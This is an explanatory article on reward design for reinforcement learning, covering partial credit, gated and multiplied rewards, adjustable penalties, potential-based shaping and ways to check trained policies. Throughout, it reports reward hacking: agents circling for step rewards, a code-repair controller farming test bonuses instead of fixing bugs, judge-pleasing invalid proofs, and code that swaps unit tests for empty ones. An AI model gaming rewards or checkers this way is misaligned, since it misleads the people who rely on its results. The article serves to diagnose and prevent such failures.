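A wrong answer earns at most 0.25 + 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.45, while a readable solution with the correct answer earns at least 1.60. With no reduction, a wrong answer could earn 2.80 and outrank many correct ones. Keeping any fraction of the 1.80 below a third preserves the order, because 1.00 plus 1.80 times that fraction is then less than 1.60.

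The 0.75 for matching isn't reduced, though, and a program can match a wrong answer. When every answer in a group is wrong, this term can outweigh all the function tests combined. Training raised accuracy on 400 problems from 43.25 to 67.50 percent, but Liu and Xie didn't report runs with other fractions.

*ScopeIF* applies a ceiling to each constraint separately. If a response meets m of n constraints, *ScopeIF* gives it:

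R = (m + average graded score of the constraints it breaks) / n

All the broken constraints together earn less credit than one satisfied constraint. In the earlier example of three length limits, the response that narrowly breaks all of them now gets 0.30 instead of 0.90, so it ranks below the one that meets two, which still gets 0.83. But a response that meets nine constraints out of ten and scores 0.9 on the last gets 0.99, almost as much as one that meets all ten. A designer who needs every constraint met would have to add a bonus for that.

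### Grading quality only after the condition holds

A gate can also apply to the main constraint itself, so that the graded part measures something else. For its general graph-generation tasks, *Graph-GRPO* uses:

R = V × (0.65 + 0.35 × q)

V is 1 if the graph is valid and 0 otherwise, and q is its average similarity to the training graphs on three structural measures. If the task is to generate trees, a 64-node graph with one extra link gets 0, even if it is typical in every other way.

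The base of 0.65 keeps the reward for valid graphs clearly above the reward for invalid ones. Without it, a valid graph with q = 0.05 would receive 0.05, hardly more than an invalid one. Once every graph in a group is valid, the base cancels out and the advantages depend only on quality. The policy can therefore learn validity first and quality later without any change to the reward.

For trees, the proportion of graphs that were valid, new and not duplicated rose from 73.5 to 97.5 percent. For planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing links, it stayed at 95.0 percent, but a measure of structural mismatch fell from 3.2 to 1.5 times the level of the training graphs. Both starting models already produced mostly valid graphs, so the gate left many rewarded outputs to compare.

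*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compared this design with weaker gates. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and had a judge model score each solution's reasoning from 1 to 5. A correct solution earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its reasoning, and an incorrect one earned 0. Accuracy was 45.65 percent with this gate, 41.30 percent when incorrect solutions could earn some reward, and 39.13 percent when the two scores were added.

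The comparison is small. Training used 105 of the dataset's 151 problems, which left about 46 for testing, and the full gate and no gate differ by about three problems. The more convincing result is that, without a gate, the judge gave 34.2 percent of incorrect solutions a reasoning score of at least 3. Many of the problems ask for a proof of a stated claim, so a model can copy the claim and surround it with plausible but invalid steps.

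Verma saw a similar problem develop during training. A search agent's reward added a score for answer accuracy to scores for using its sources and avoiding needless or repeated searches. By step 1,000 the training reward was about 0.50, but the proportion of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Verma then multiplied the other scores by a smooth gate:

R = F + F × σ(F) × (other scores)

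The gate is F × σ(F), where F is the word overlap with the correct answer and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The gate's value is 0 when F is 0, 0.31 when F is 0.5, and 0.73 when F is 1. Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking.

This formula also gates the penalties. An agent that repeats the same search twenty times loses reward for it if its answer is correct, but not if its answer is completely wrong. For web tasks, Verma recommends keeping penalties for loops and unsafe actions outside the gate so that they always apply. The search agent would probably benefit from the same change.

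### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying graded scores prevents a policy from offsetting a very poor score with a very good one. Scores of 0.97 and 0.30 have a higher mean than two scores of 0.60 (0.635 against 0.60), but a lower product (0.29 against 0.36).

*C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to modify molecules, compares two smooth ways to approximate "all constraints satisfied". One is the geometric mean R, the Nth root of the product of N scores. R increases with each score rⱼ at a rate of R/(N × rⱼ), so a small increase in the lowest score raises R the most. The other is a soft minimum, which depends almost entirely on the lowest score.

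Neither approach penalizes near misses much. A share of 0.97 multiplied by a perfect score of 1 is still 0.97. Raising the share to a high power, such as 50, reduces 0.97 to 0.22, but it also reduces 0.90 to 0.005. The reward then hardly distinguishes a share of 0.90 from one of 0.50, unless GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the difference.

When reward terms are multiplied together, they must all be non-negative. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) multiplies a robot's reward by 1 − δ when the robot breaks a constraint. If the reward were −1 and δ were 0.5, breaking the constraint would raise the reward to −0.5.

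Multiplying scores can also create stages. The robot's reward multiplies a score for moving the base near a target by a score for positioning the arm. Far from the target, the robot gains mostly by moving closer. Within a certain distance, the first score stops rising, so the robot can increase its reward only by improving the arm's position.

When scores are multiplied, a single zero makes the whole product zero, which brings back the weakness of a pass-fail reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) avoids this by limiting how much each kind of fault can reduce the reward. It multiplies the reward by 1 − λₖ × rₖ for each kind of fault, where rₖ is the proportion of reasoning steps with that fault and λₖ is below 1. With λₖ = 0.5, even a solution in which every step is redundant keeps half its reward.

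### Letting training adjust the penalty

The bonus inequality requires the designer to know L, the most that a repair can cost in other terms. *Constrained reinforcement learning* avoids this by asking for an acceptable failure rate and adjusting the penalty until the policy meets it. The adjustable penalty, λ, is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. If J is the average of the other rewards, F̄ is the policy's failure rate and d is the highest acceptable rate, training seeks the best policy for:

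J − λ × (F̄ − d)

After each batch, the multiplier changes by a small step η, but never falls below zero:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (F̄ − d))

Suppose half the structures are disconnected, the designer accepts 5 percent, and η is 0.1. Then λ rises by 0.045 after each batch and reaches 0.9 after twenty batches if the failure rate stays the same. Eventually the penalty exceeds the reward the policy would lose by repairing the structures, and it starts repairing them. Once the failure rate drops below 5 percent, λ falls again. A near miss with a share of 0.97 earns 0.97 − λ from the connectivity terms, so its reward keeps falling while more than 5 percent of outputs fail.

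Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that if the designer adds the reward and the penalties before GRPO normalizes them, raising the multiplier for one constraint also changes how strongly the policy responds to the main reward and to every other constraint. This happens because GRPO divides the total by its standard deviation, which depends on the multipliers. They instead compute a separate advantage for each term, with its own mean and standard deviation, and then add the advantages using the multipliers as weights.

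They tested both methods in a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. They allowed each kind of failure 1 percent of the time. Combining the advantages made training more stable and kept the agent's failure rates closer to those limits. They also report better adherence to constraints in driving and maths tasks.

Verma found the opposite for fixed weights. Scaling each score separately gave correctness no more influence than the penalty for repeated searches, and the search agent did worse. The two results are compatible because an adjusted multiplier, unlike a fixed weight, can restore the influence of a neglected constraint. So separate scaling makes more sense when the weights can change during training.

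An adjusted penalty works only if some outputs succeed. If every output in a group fails, they all receive the same penalty and it cancels out. The multiplier then keeps growing without affecting what the policy learns, and the first few successes may cause very large updates.

### When a gate removes the signal again

A gate gives every blocked output the same reward, so it can recreate the problem that partial credit was meant to solve. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that when all rewards in a group are equal, only the penalty for drifting from the starting model affects the update.

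For a gated graded reward, one passing output isn't enough. If seven outputs earn 0 and one earns anything above 0, GRPO gives that one an advantage of √7, or 2.65, whether its reward is 0.1 or 1. The graded part has an effect only when at least two outputs pass the gate. For groups of eight independent outputs, the chances are:

| Chance that an output passes the gate | None pass | Exactly one passes | Two or more pass |
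|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| 30% | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 3% | 96% |

A gate therefore works best on a condition that the starting policy already meets fairly often. Several gates in a row can be much stricter than they look. If the policy meets each of three independent conditions half the time, only one output in eight passes all three.

When too few outputs pass, the designer can choose different prompts. For one training set, Mishra and colleagues kept only tasks that an earlier version of the model had solved in one to three of four trials. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which trains a model on Sudoku puzzles shown as images, postpones puzzles that are still too hard and brings them back as the model improves. It keeps a pass-fail reward for the solution because rewarding the share of correct cells reinforced grids that satisfied some local rules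 but were invalid as a whole.

The designer can also generate more outputs that pass. *Graph-GRPO* has a refinement step that takes its highest-scoring graphs, adds a little noise and regenerates them. This explores the area around good graphs, where valid ones are more common.

Otherwise, the gate can start soft, as Verma recommends, letting some reward through early in training and becoming strict once the model sometimes succeeds. Capping the reward for failures at a low value does much the same without a schedule. If failures get 0.1 × s and a full pass gets 1, GRPO gives the failures in an all-fail group the same advantages as the plain share would, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.1. If the group contains a full pass, that output gets nearly all the positive advantage. With RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the updates from all-fail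 groups would be ten times smaller. If the share ranks failures badly, as it did for the Sudoku grids, a strict gate with easier prompts is the better choice, because under GRPO a low cap reinforces the wrong failures in all-fail groups just as strongly as the plain share would.

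## Rewarding progress while a structure is being built

A policy that builds a structure step by step can get a reward after every step as well as at the end. A final score of 0.96 for a table doesn't show which brick was loose, but with a reward for each step, the score drops when the policy places that brick.

### Difference rewards

The simplest step reward is the change in a score. If f is the score and Gₜ is the structure after step t, then:

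reward for step t = f(Gₜ) − f(Gₜ₋₁)

Suppose a policy starts with five separate pieces, and the number of components after each step is 4, 4, 2 and 1. If f is minus the number of components, the four steps earn 1, 0, 2 and 1. The total is 4, the difference between the first count and the last. This always works out, because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

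(f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + (f₃ − f₂) + (f₄ − f₃) = f₄ − f₀

The policy can't change the starting score, so it gets the highest total by reaching the highest final score. Difference rewards are therefore a graded reward spread over the building steps, and they still reward partial success. A policy that stops at two components keeps 3 of the 4 points.

Rewarding each step by how much it changes a score f is no problem if f is what the designer wants. Angileri, Lombardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematization of the Wagner Framework*, use these difference rewards to search for counterexamples in graph theory. If the conjecture is that some quantity f is never above zero, any graph with a positive f disproves it. The policy builds a graph link by link and receives either a single reward at the end or difference rewards, which give the same total if the starting score is zero. Angileri and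 colleagues suggest that difference rewards may suit algorithms that learn from each step, or help a researcher see what a single action does.

They also warn that *discounting* makes it hard to design a reliable reward. Many algorithms multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so the total no longer depends only on the final score. With γ = 0.9, a policy that goes from five components to two in its first step and then stops improving earns 3. A policy that joins all five in its fourth step earns 4 × 0.9³, or 2.92. The first policy earns more, despite leaving the structure unfinished, because its gains came earlier.

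### Potential-based shaping

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards that guide a policy towards its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a number for every state that says roughly how promising the state is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns this extra reward:

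F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever the original reward was, a policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, though a poorly chosen potential can slow learning down. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

When γ is 1, the formula looks exactly like a difference reward with Φ in place of f. Yet difference rewards pay for partial success and potential-based shaping is supposed not to. The explanation lies in how the episode ends, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out by adding up the extra rewards over an episode of N steps:

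total with shaping = original total + γᴺ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The term for the first state is the same whatever the policy does, but the term for the last state depends on where the policy ends up, so it can change which policy is best. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 100 with a potential of 10 and the other worth nothing with a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the worthless ending yields 1,000γ and the good one yields 100 + 10γ, so the worthless ending has the higher total reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

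The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out. The same half-built structure can therefore have its normal potential in one episode and zero in another that ends there.

#### The five pieces again

Let the potential be 1 minus the number of components, which is −4 for five pieces and 0 for a connected structure. Every episode lasts four steps, with no discounting and a pass-fail reward of 1 available at the end.

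| Component counts | Difference rewards | Total | Shaping rewards | Total | Shaping plus pass-fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 4, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 4 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 3 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Every episode receives a total of 4 points of shaping reward, even if the policy joins nothing, so only the pass-fail reward separates success from failure. The last shaping reward keeps this total equal by giving unfinished structures exactly the points they failed to earn, although this looks like a mistake. If a designer keeps the normal potential at the end instead, the scheme goes back to difference rewards, which give partial credit.

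If the totals are all the same, shaping can help only by changing when the policy gets its reward. Some algorithms estimate how much reward will follow each action, and these can learn to rate joining two pieces highly long before they produce a finished structure. For certain algorithms of this kind, shaping has the same effect as starting with estimates that already match the potential. This help is temporary, because if no episode ever succeeds, accurate estimates will eventually give every route the same total.

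Designers can also change the potential during training. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Devlin and Kudenko with extending the theorem to potentials that change over time in 2012.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover a finished output

A language model that writes a whole brick list and receives one score has, from the reward's point of view, taken a single step from the prompt to the finished output. The episode stops there, so the potential of the output must be zero:

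F = γ × 0 − Φ(prompt) = −Φ(prompt)

This is a constant, the same for a connected table, a near miss and 200 scattered cubes, so any baseline removes it. Adding the share of attached voxels to the reward would give the finished output a potential equal to that share, which the condition rules out. A designer therefore can't justify partial credit on a finished output as potential-based shaping.

That doesn't prove the partial credit harmful, but the designer has to justify it from the facts of the task.

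Treating each brick as a separate step makes real shaping possible, since a program can measure connectedness after every brick. Shaping wouldn't help basic GRPO, however, which computes one advantage from the total reward of each output. All the outputs in a rollout group start from the same prompt, so shaping adds the same amount to each total and leaves the advantages unchanged. If every output in the group fails, the advantages are all still zero. To benefit from shaping, the designer needs an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps.

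### When nothing charges for losses

A designer who wants to encourage progress without punishing setbacks might reward every gain but not penalize losses. Suppose adding a link that joins two components earns 1 point and removing it has no penalty. In an episode of 100 steps, a policy can add and remove the same link 50 times and earn 50 points, while joining all five pieces without removing any links earns only 4. If the episode also ends once the structure is connected, finishing early prevents the policy from earning more points, so the reward discourages it.

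A bonus for full connection would have to exceed 46 points to make finishing worthwhile here, and more in a longer episode. To stop the loop, the charge for each removal has to equal the full point gained, because each round trip still earns half a point if the charge is only half a point.

The best-known case is the simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent first to balance and then to ride to a goal. In an early attempt, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) instead describes the bicycle as circling the goal at varying distances. Both paths earn reward on every lap, because part of each lap leads closer to the goal.

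Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns a point for each metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the agent about 60 metres closer on one half of each lap and takes it back on the other, so each lap earns about 60 points. After seventeen laps, the agent has earned more than it would have by riding to the goal.

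Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of this kind to rewards that aren't differences of a potential. When the reward is such a difference, riding away from the goal subtracts what riding closer added, so a full lap adds nothing. DeepMind (2020) gives another example from a boat-racing game, where the agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The designers had rewarded an event that the boat could repeat without first undoing it, so no penalty cancelled the reward.

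If steps that lower the score must go unpenalized, the designer can reward only improvements on the structure's best score so far. Removing a link and adding it back then earns no reward. The total reward becomes the best score reached minus the starting score, but the policy isn't rewarded for keeping the structure in that state until the end.

### Three ways to reward a builder

Three published systems build or edit a structure in steps, and their rewards relate differently to what the designers wanted.

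#### Game levels: paying for each improvement

*PCGRL* trained policies to design game levels by editing a random map one tile at a time. In its simplest task, the policy has to connect all the empty tiles in a map of solid and empty tiles, and lengthen the map's longest path by at least 20 tiles, where a path is the shortest route between two points. The policy gets a positive reward for changes that bring the map closer to the goal and a negative one for changes that take it further away. The episode ends when the map meets the goal or the policy reaches its limit on changes.

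*PCGRL* trained three kinds of policy. One had to edit whichever tile came up next, one moved from tile to tile, and one could change any tile at any time. The paper trained three models of each kind and tested each on 40 random maps. It shows success rates for the connected-map task only as curves, and describes all three kinds as performing well when they could make enough changes. Random edits succeeded 0 percent of the time. In training, a policy could change at most 20 percent of the tiles, but in testing the success rate kept rising until the limit was about 40 percent.

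One of the harder tasks was to build a level of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing crates onto targets, that takes at least 18 steps to solve. With no limit on changes, 86.7, 88.3 and 67.5 percent of the levels were solvable, depending on the kind of policy, but most took fewer than 18 steps. We would expect policies rewarded for partial success to meet the easier requirement and miss the harder one, but the reward isn't the only possible explanation. The models were still improving when training stopped, and the program that checked the levels could solve only simple ones.

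Unlike potential-based shaping, this reward isn't guaranteed to preserve the intended objective, though it blocks the simplest loops by punishing backward moves. The policy keeps the rewards it has earned on an almost finished level. If it can reach the goal from any starting map, doing so should still be the best strategy or nearly the best. Otherwise, the reward favours the level that comes closest to the goal, which people may not want to play.

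#### Computer networks: paying only at the end

Doorman, Darvariu and colleagues (2022) chose not to reward progress in *Dynamic Network Reconfiguration for Entropy Maximization using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy rewires a computer network to confuse an intruder who has a map of part of it. Each rewiring adds one link and removes another, and the policy can rewire up to 15 percent of the links. The network must stay connected to keep working for its owners.

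The reward is zero until the last step. If the network is then connected, the policy receives the increase in *entropy*, which here measures how unpredictable the network's layout is. If the network is disconnected, the policy gets the same penalty whether it has cut off one computer or half of them. Doorman and colleagues delayed the reward so that the policy could temporarily disconnect the network on the way to a better layout. Waiting until the end also avoids a connectivity check after every step.

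Connectedness remains a pass-fail condition, so a nearly connected network earns no partial credit. A policy can still learn to risk failure if the penalty is small. Suppose a safe strategy earns 1, a riskier one earns 1.2 when it works, and a disconnected network earns −1. The riskier strategy has the higher average reward as long as it disconnects the network less than about 9 percent of the time.

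A reward this sparse probably works here because the policy starts from a connected network and adds each new link before removing an old one. The policy only has to avoid breaking the constraint, which is much easier than satisfying it from scratch.

Entropy is only a proxy for how hard the network is to navigate, so Doorman and colleagues also simulated an intruder and counted the unfamiliar links it had to explore. On a real network of 461 machines, their best policy raised this count by 136 percent compared with random rewiring. But on one family of artificial networks, made by rewiring a few links in a regular ring, the policy continued to raise entropy as the networks grew, while the count fell rapidly.

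#### Random graphs: continuing until the constraint holds

*Reinforcement Learning for Graph Generation under a Hard Assortativity Constraint* (Choi, Jo and Lee, 2026) combined step rewards with a large reward for success. *Assortativity*, written ρ, measures whether nodes with many links tend to link to one another. Network researchers need random graphs with a chosen ρ for comparison. The policy produces them by swapping the ends of two links at a time, which doesn't change how many links each node has.

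The reward for each swap is:

r = (φ after the swap − φ before it) − 0.001 + 100 if ρ is within the tolerance

The potential φ rises steeply near the target ρ*:

φ = (|ρ*| + 0.005) / (|ρ* − ρ| + 0.005)

For a target of 0.4, φ is 1 when ρ is 0, about 3.9 when ρ is 0.1 away from the target, and 27 when ρ is 0.01 away. φ reaches 40.5 when ρ is 0.005 away, which is the edge of the tolerance used in training.

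Choi and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping, but it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. They discount future rewards with γ = 0.997 but leave γ out of the potential difference, and they don't set the potential to zero when an episode ends. A graph that ends 0.01 from its target therefore keeps about 26 points of partial credit, before discounting.

Because γ is missing, a policy could collect a small reward by moving back and forth between 0.02 and 0.01 from the target. It would gain 10.8 points on the way in and lose them one step later, when discounting makes the loss count slightly less than the gain. After the step penalties, each round trip would earn about 0.03.

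Neither flaw is likely to matter, because the reward for success is so large. Continuing that loop forever would be worth about 5 points. Training used 20 million swaps for about 120,000 graphs, or roughly 167 per graph, and the reward for success is still worth about 61 points when discounted over that many steps. The best policy should therefore reach the target, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

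The generation procedure also protects against near misses, because the trained policy keeps swapping links until the graph meets the constraint. A weak policy only takes longer. When Choi and colleagues hid the number of links at each node from the policy, it never reached the most extreme negative target within 100,000 swaps. The complete system needed at most a tenth as many swaps as the standard random method, with a tolerance of 0.001, five times stricter than in training. Choi and colleagues didn't train a version with only the success reward, so it isn't clear how much the step rewards contributed.

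Researchers would also like the policy to generate every graph that meets the constraint with equal probability. Choi and colleagues checked this on ten-node graphs, where they could list every possibility. For one target, the policy's choices were close to uniform, but for another, it produced several of the valid graphs too rarely. The reward did not depend on how uniformly the policy sampled, so even a policy that always meets the constraint can produce a biased sample of the graphs that satisfy it.

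## Checking whether the policy learned the property or the score

A rising graded reward can mean that more outputs satisfy the constraint, that failing outputs have moved a little closer to passing, or that the policy has found a way to raise the score without making the outputs more useful. The reward curve looks the same in each case, so the designer has to examine the outputs.

### Three ways to fail with a high reward

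A policy can satisfy a high share of a constraint without satisfying all of it. In the brick structures generated by Xu and colleagues, the mean connectivity ratio was 0.97, but only 49 percent of the structures were connected. This failure is specific to graded rewards, because a pass-fail reward gives no credit for a near miss.

A policy can also satisfy the constraint but miss its purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) trained a model that proposes crystal structures, in the hope of finding new compounds. Their benchmark counts a structure if it is close to stable, matches no known material and differs from the model's other outputs. One GRPO run raised the proportion of such structures from 13.4 to 37.6 percent. But 53.5 percent of them were single elements in new arrangements, such as magnesium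 with its atoms packed differently, which meet the benchmark's conditions but aren't new compounds. Without them the yield was about 17.5 percent, so most of the apparent gain did not come from new compounds.

The remedy was to give single-element structures the lowest basic reward. With this and the other safeguards, the yield reached 45.5 percent, and only 4 of the 1,138 structures counted contained a single element.

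In other cases the checker accepts output that doesn't satisfy the constraint at all. An earlier version of the crystal reward didn't cap the credit for stability, and the policy moved towards combinations of elements for which the energy-estimation program gives impossibly low values. Code that replaces its unit tests with empty ones exploits a code checker in a similar way.

A pass-fail reward based on the same checker would give full credit to the repacked elements and the replaced tests. Switching to one can therefore fix near misses, but not a badly chosen constraint or a faulty checker.

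### What to measure

The designer needs a few hundred prompts that the policy never saw in training, with several outputs per prompt from both the policy and the starting model. Outputs for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so adding prompts improves reliability more than adding outputs per prompt does.

| Check | Bad result | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| Full-satisfaction rate beside the mean share | The share rises but the rate hardly moves | A bonus for a full pass, or a switch to a pass-fail reward |
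| Distribution of shares | Nearly all outputs sit just below 1 and almost none pass | Examples or easier prompts that teach the missing step, then a bonus |
| Item counts and sizes | Outputs shrink, or grow while the number of failed items stays the same | A fixed denominator and a penalty for missing parts |
| Pass rate of each item | One item stays low or falls while the others rise | More weight on that item, easier prompts that require it, or a pass-fail reward for the whole set |
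| Independent checker | Outputs pass the training checker but fail the other one | A repaired checker, and new training from a model that hasn't learned the exploit |
| Pass-fail run from the same starting model | The pass-fail run satisfies the constraint more often | A shorter graded warm-up, or none |

Suppose a task calls for structures of 100 parts, and a designer samples 1,000 of them before and after training with a graded reward:

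| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Full-satisfaction rate | 4% | 6% |
| Failed outputs with a share of 0.9 or more | 8% | 88% |
| Outputs with a share below 0.9 | 88% | 6% |
| Mean number of parts | 100 | 71 |

The full-satisfaction rate rose by only two percentage points, about the margin of error for samples this size, although the mean share of constraints satisfied suggests that training went well.

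#### Looking for a pile just below 1

A histogram of the share of constraints satisfied shows where the failures fall. Full passes need their own bar, because a bar covering 0.95 to 1 would group them with near misses.

The plot can also distinguish policies that have the same averages. Suppose two policies each have a mean share of 0.95 and a full-satisfaction rate of 50 percent. Under the first policy, every failed output has a share of 0.90. Under the second, 80 percent of failed outputs have a share of 0.975 and the rest have a share of 0.60. The second policy's near misses and its much worse failures probably need different remedies. The worse failures may all come from a few prompts that are too hard or impossible.

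In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks on synthetic websites, such as ordering a product. They measured the *high-progress failure rate*, which is the share of runs with a progress score above 0.8 that still failed. In the example above, with a cut-off of 0.9, this rate rises from 67 percent before training to 94 percent after. The 67 percent comes from the 12 percent of outputs that score at least 0.9 before training, since 8 percent of all outputs score that high and still fail. The cut-off has to suit the number of items. A prompt with four instructions has no possible score between 0.75 and 1, so it makes more sense to count the outputs that break exactly one instruction.

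They compared three ways of scoring progress. One gave credit for visible actions such as clicks and typing, another asked a language model to judge the page, and the third checked the website's database. Many runs with high scores for visible actions had failed. The language model was better but still overestimated progress when the page looked right and the database was wrong. The database score had the lowest high-progress failure rate. If many high-scoring outputs fail, the measure may therefore be at fault, and a designer can compare alternatives on the outputs already sampled, without retraining.

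Looking at twenty or so outputs from the pile also helps. If most have the same fault, such as a loose brick under the tabletop, the policy may never have learned one step. A few correct examples will then probably help more than a bonus for full passes.

#### Checking that the outputs are still the same size

In the example, the attached share rose from 0.62 to 0.95, but the structures also shrank from 100 parts to 71. Training therefore added only about 5 attached parts per structure, from 62 to about 67. The loose parts mostly disappeared because the policy stopped building them. If it had enlarged the main piece instead, the number of parts would have risen.

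Training can also change how many outputs are valid. After training, 69.8 percent of the crystals that Prakash and colleagues generated passed the basic structural checks, down from 94.1 percent. Among the valid crystals, which are the only ones the benchmark includes in its stability rate, 75.8 percent were close to stable. Among all the crystals generated, the figure is about 53 percent. The headline yield of 45.5 percent is calculated over all generated crystals, so it isn't inflated by leaving out the invalid ones.

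#### Finding the items that the policy gave up on

A policy with a mean score of 0.79 over five instructions could be following each of them 79 percent of the time, or following four of them 98 percent of the time and the fifth 3 percent of the time. Separate pass rates for each instruction show which is happening. Shang and colleagues found the second pattern with two instructions, when partial credit taught a model only the easier one.

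Each item's pass rate should be compared with the starting model's. An item that began at 3 percent and stayed there was probably too hard to learn from the available signal. An item that fell from 40 percent to 3 percent more likely conflicts with the others, and the policy stopped satisfying it because that raised the total score. Giving the item more weight may be enough in the second case, but in the first the policy has too few successes to reinforce.

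Individual voxels can't be matched from one structure to the next, so a designer has to group them, for example by height above the ground or by the size of the brick they belong to. If loose voxels occur almost entirely in the top third of each structure, the average share won't show that the policy's failures are concentrated there.

The full-satisfaction rate should also appear next to the lowest pass rate for any single item, which it can't exceed. If every item passes at least 90 percent of the time but only 50 percent of outputs pass in full, the failures are spread over many items, and reweighting the items is unlikely to help.

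### Counting the actions that earn reward

When a reward gives credit for individual steps, the designer should also count how often the policy takes each rewarded action and measure how much each term contributes to the total reward. A small student study of code repair shows what designers can learn from these measurements.

The students trained a tiny controller, with about 7,000 parameters, to direct a language model that they left unchanged. At each of up to 20 steps, the controller chose one of eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a test, running the tests or finishing. A pass-fail reward gave 1 point for finishing with all the available tests passing. A second version subtracted a small penalty for the text generated and the tests run. A third, the shaped reward, added eight bonuses and penalties to encourage careful checking. For example, running the tests after an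 edit earned 0.02, and a valid new test earned 0.05, plus 0.10 if it caught a bug.

| Reward | Success on 29 held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Pass-fail | 0.736 |
| Pass-fail with a charge for resources | 0.782 |
| Shaped | 0.000 |

Under the shaped reward, the controller collected bonuses until it ran out of steps, and its success rate was 0.0 with all five random seeds. It ran the tests in 31 percent of its actions, compared with 8 percent under the reward that penalized resource use. It chose to finish in 4 percent of its actions, compared with 19 percent, and its average episode lasted 14.5 steps instead of 5.2.

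This is unsurprising given the size of the bonuses. Each new test that catches a bug earns 0.15 in total, so seven of them earn more than the one point for repairing the program, before small penalties for repetition. Tests can catch the bug only while it remains, so a controller that repairs the program can no longer earn these bonuses.

Four of the five controllers solved 80 to 90 percent of a smaller set of problems early in training, but all of them had collapsed to zero by the middle of the run. A designer who tested the policy only once, at the early peak, would have approved it. The collapse happened even though the students had already limited the bonus for running tests to the first run after each edit.

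The study tested one set of bonuses on a very small controller in a short training run. The language model scored 0.793 with a single attempt and no controller, so none of the three rewards produced a useful controller. The study shows how the failure works, but not how common it is in larger models.

#### Reward flooding

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, describe a similar fault that they call *reward flooding*, in which small rewards for every step add up until they outweigh the reward for completing the task. They asked a language model to write reward functions for small grid worlds, including one where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned it 1 point, the most it could get for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed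 the task only about 5 percent of the time.

To catch such cases, they trained each agent briefly and flagged any whose average reward was above 0.5 but whose success rate was below 20 percent. The language model then received a warning, the results and its own code, and revised the code up to three times. On the key-and-door task, the success rate reached 97.6 percent, compared with an average of 58.3 percent for the model's first attempts, 2.3 percent without any extra reward, and 100 percent with a reward function written by hand.

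The alarm explains only part of the improvement, because the warnings came with a list of common faults that the first attempts had been written without. Wang and colleagues also tried including that list from the start, and compared first attempts with rewritten ones for three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically reliable. Choosing the best of three independent first attempts also worked well and reached 92.3 percent on the key-and-door task.

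The alarm also raised false warnings. In a small test on another task, removing it increased the success rate from 71 to 100 percent, apparently because unnecessary rewrites had damaged rewards that worked. Simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero. The alarm went off every time, and the language model removed useful terms from the reward. When the reward is high but successes are few, it is better to check what the policy does than to change the reward automatically.

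If the policy is collecting step rewards, the designer can limit each milestone's reward to once per episode. The agent then gets a reward the first time it picks up the key and nothing for walking in circles.

### Using a checker that training never touched

The designer needs a second checker that works differently from the training checker, because rerunning that one can't reveal its mistakes. The designer should then look at the outputs on which the two disagree.

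The crystal reward used a fast machine-learned estimate of energy. Prakash and colleagues tested 67 structures with a slower quantum-mechanical calculation, and the two methods agreed on 63. This is good evidence that the estimate was mostly right, but it doesn't show whether the structures served their intended purpose. The evaluation code of two other research projects would also have accepted the single-element structures, because it defines a new material in much the same way. Only someone who knows what the outputs are for can catch this kind of failure, by reading a few dozen that passed.

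The second checker matters most when the first one also guided the design. Zhang and colleagues used a program to find and repair tasks that nobody could complete on their synthetic websites, and then had to show that the repairs were real. That program classified 94.8 percent of the repaired tasks as feasible. A separately written program that searched in a different order classified 92.9 percent as feasible, and the researchers found 91.7 percent feasible when they replayed a sample by hand. The gap of two or three points is reassuring, because a gap of twenty would have meant that the repairs mainly satisfied the program that guided them.

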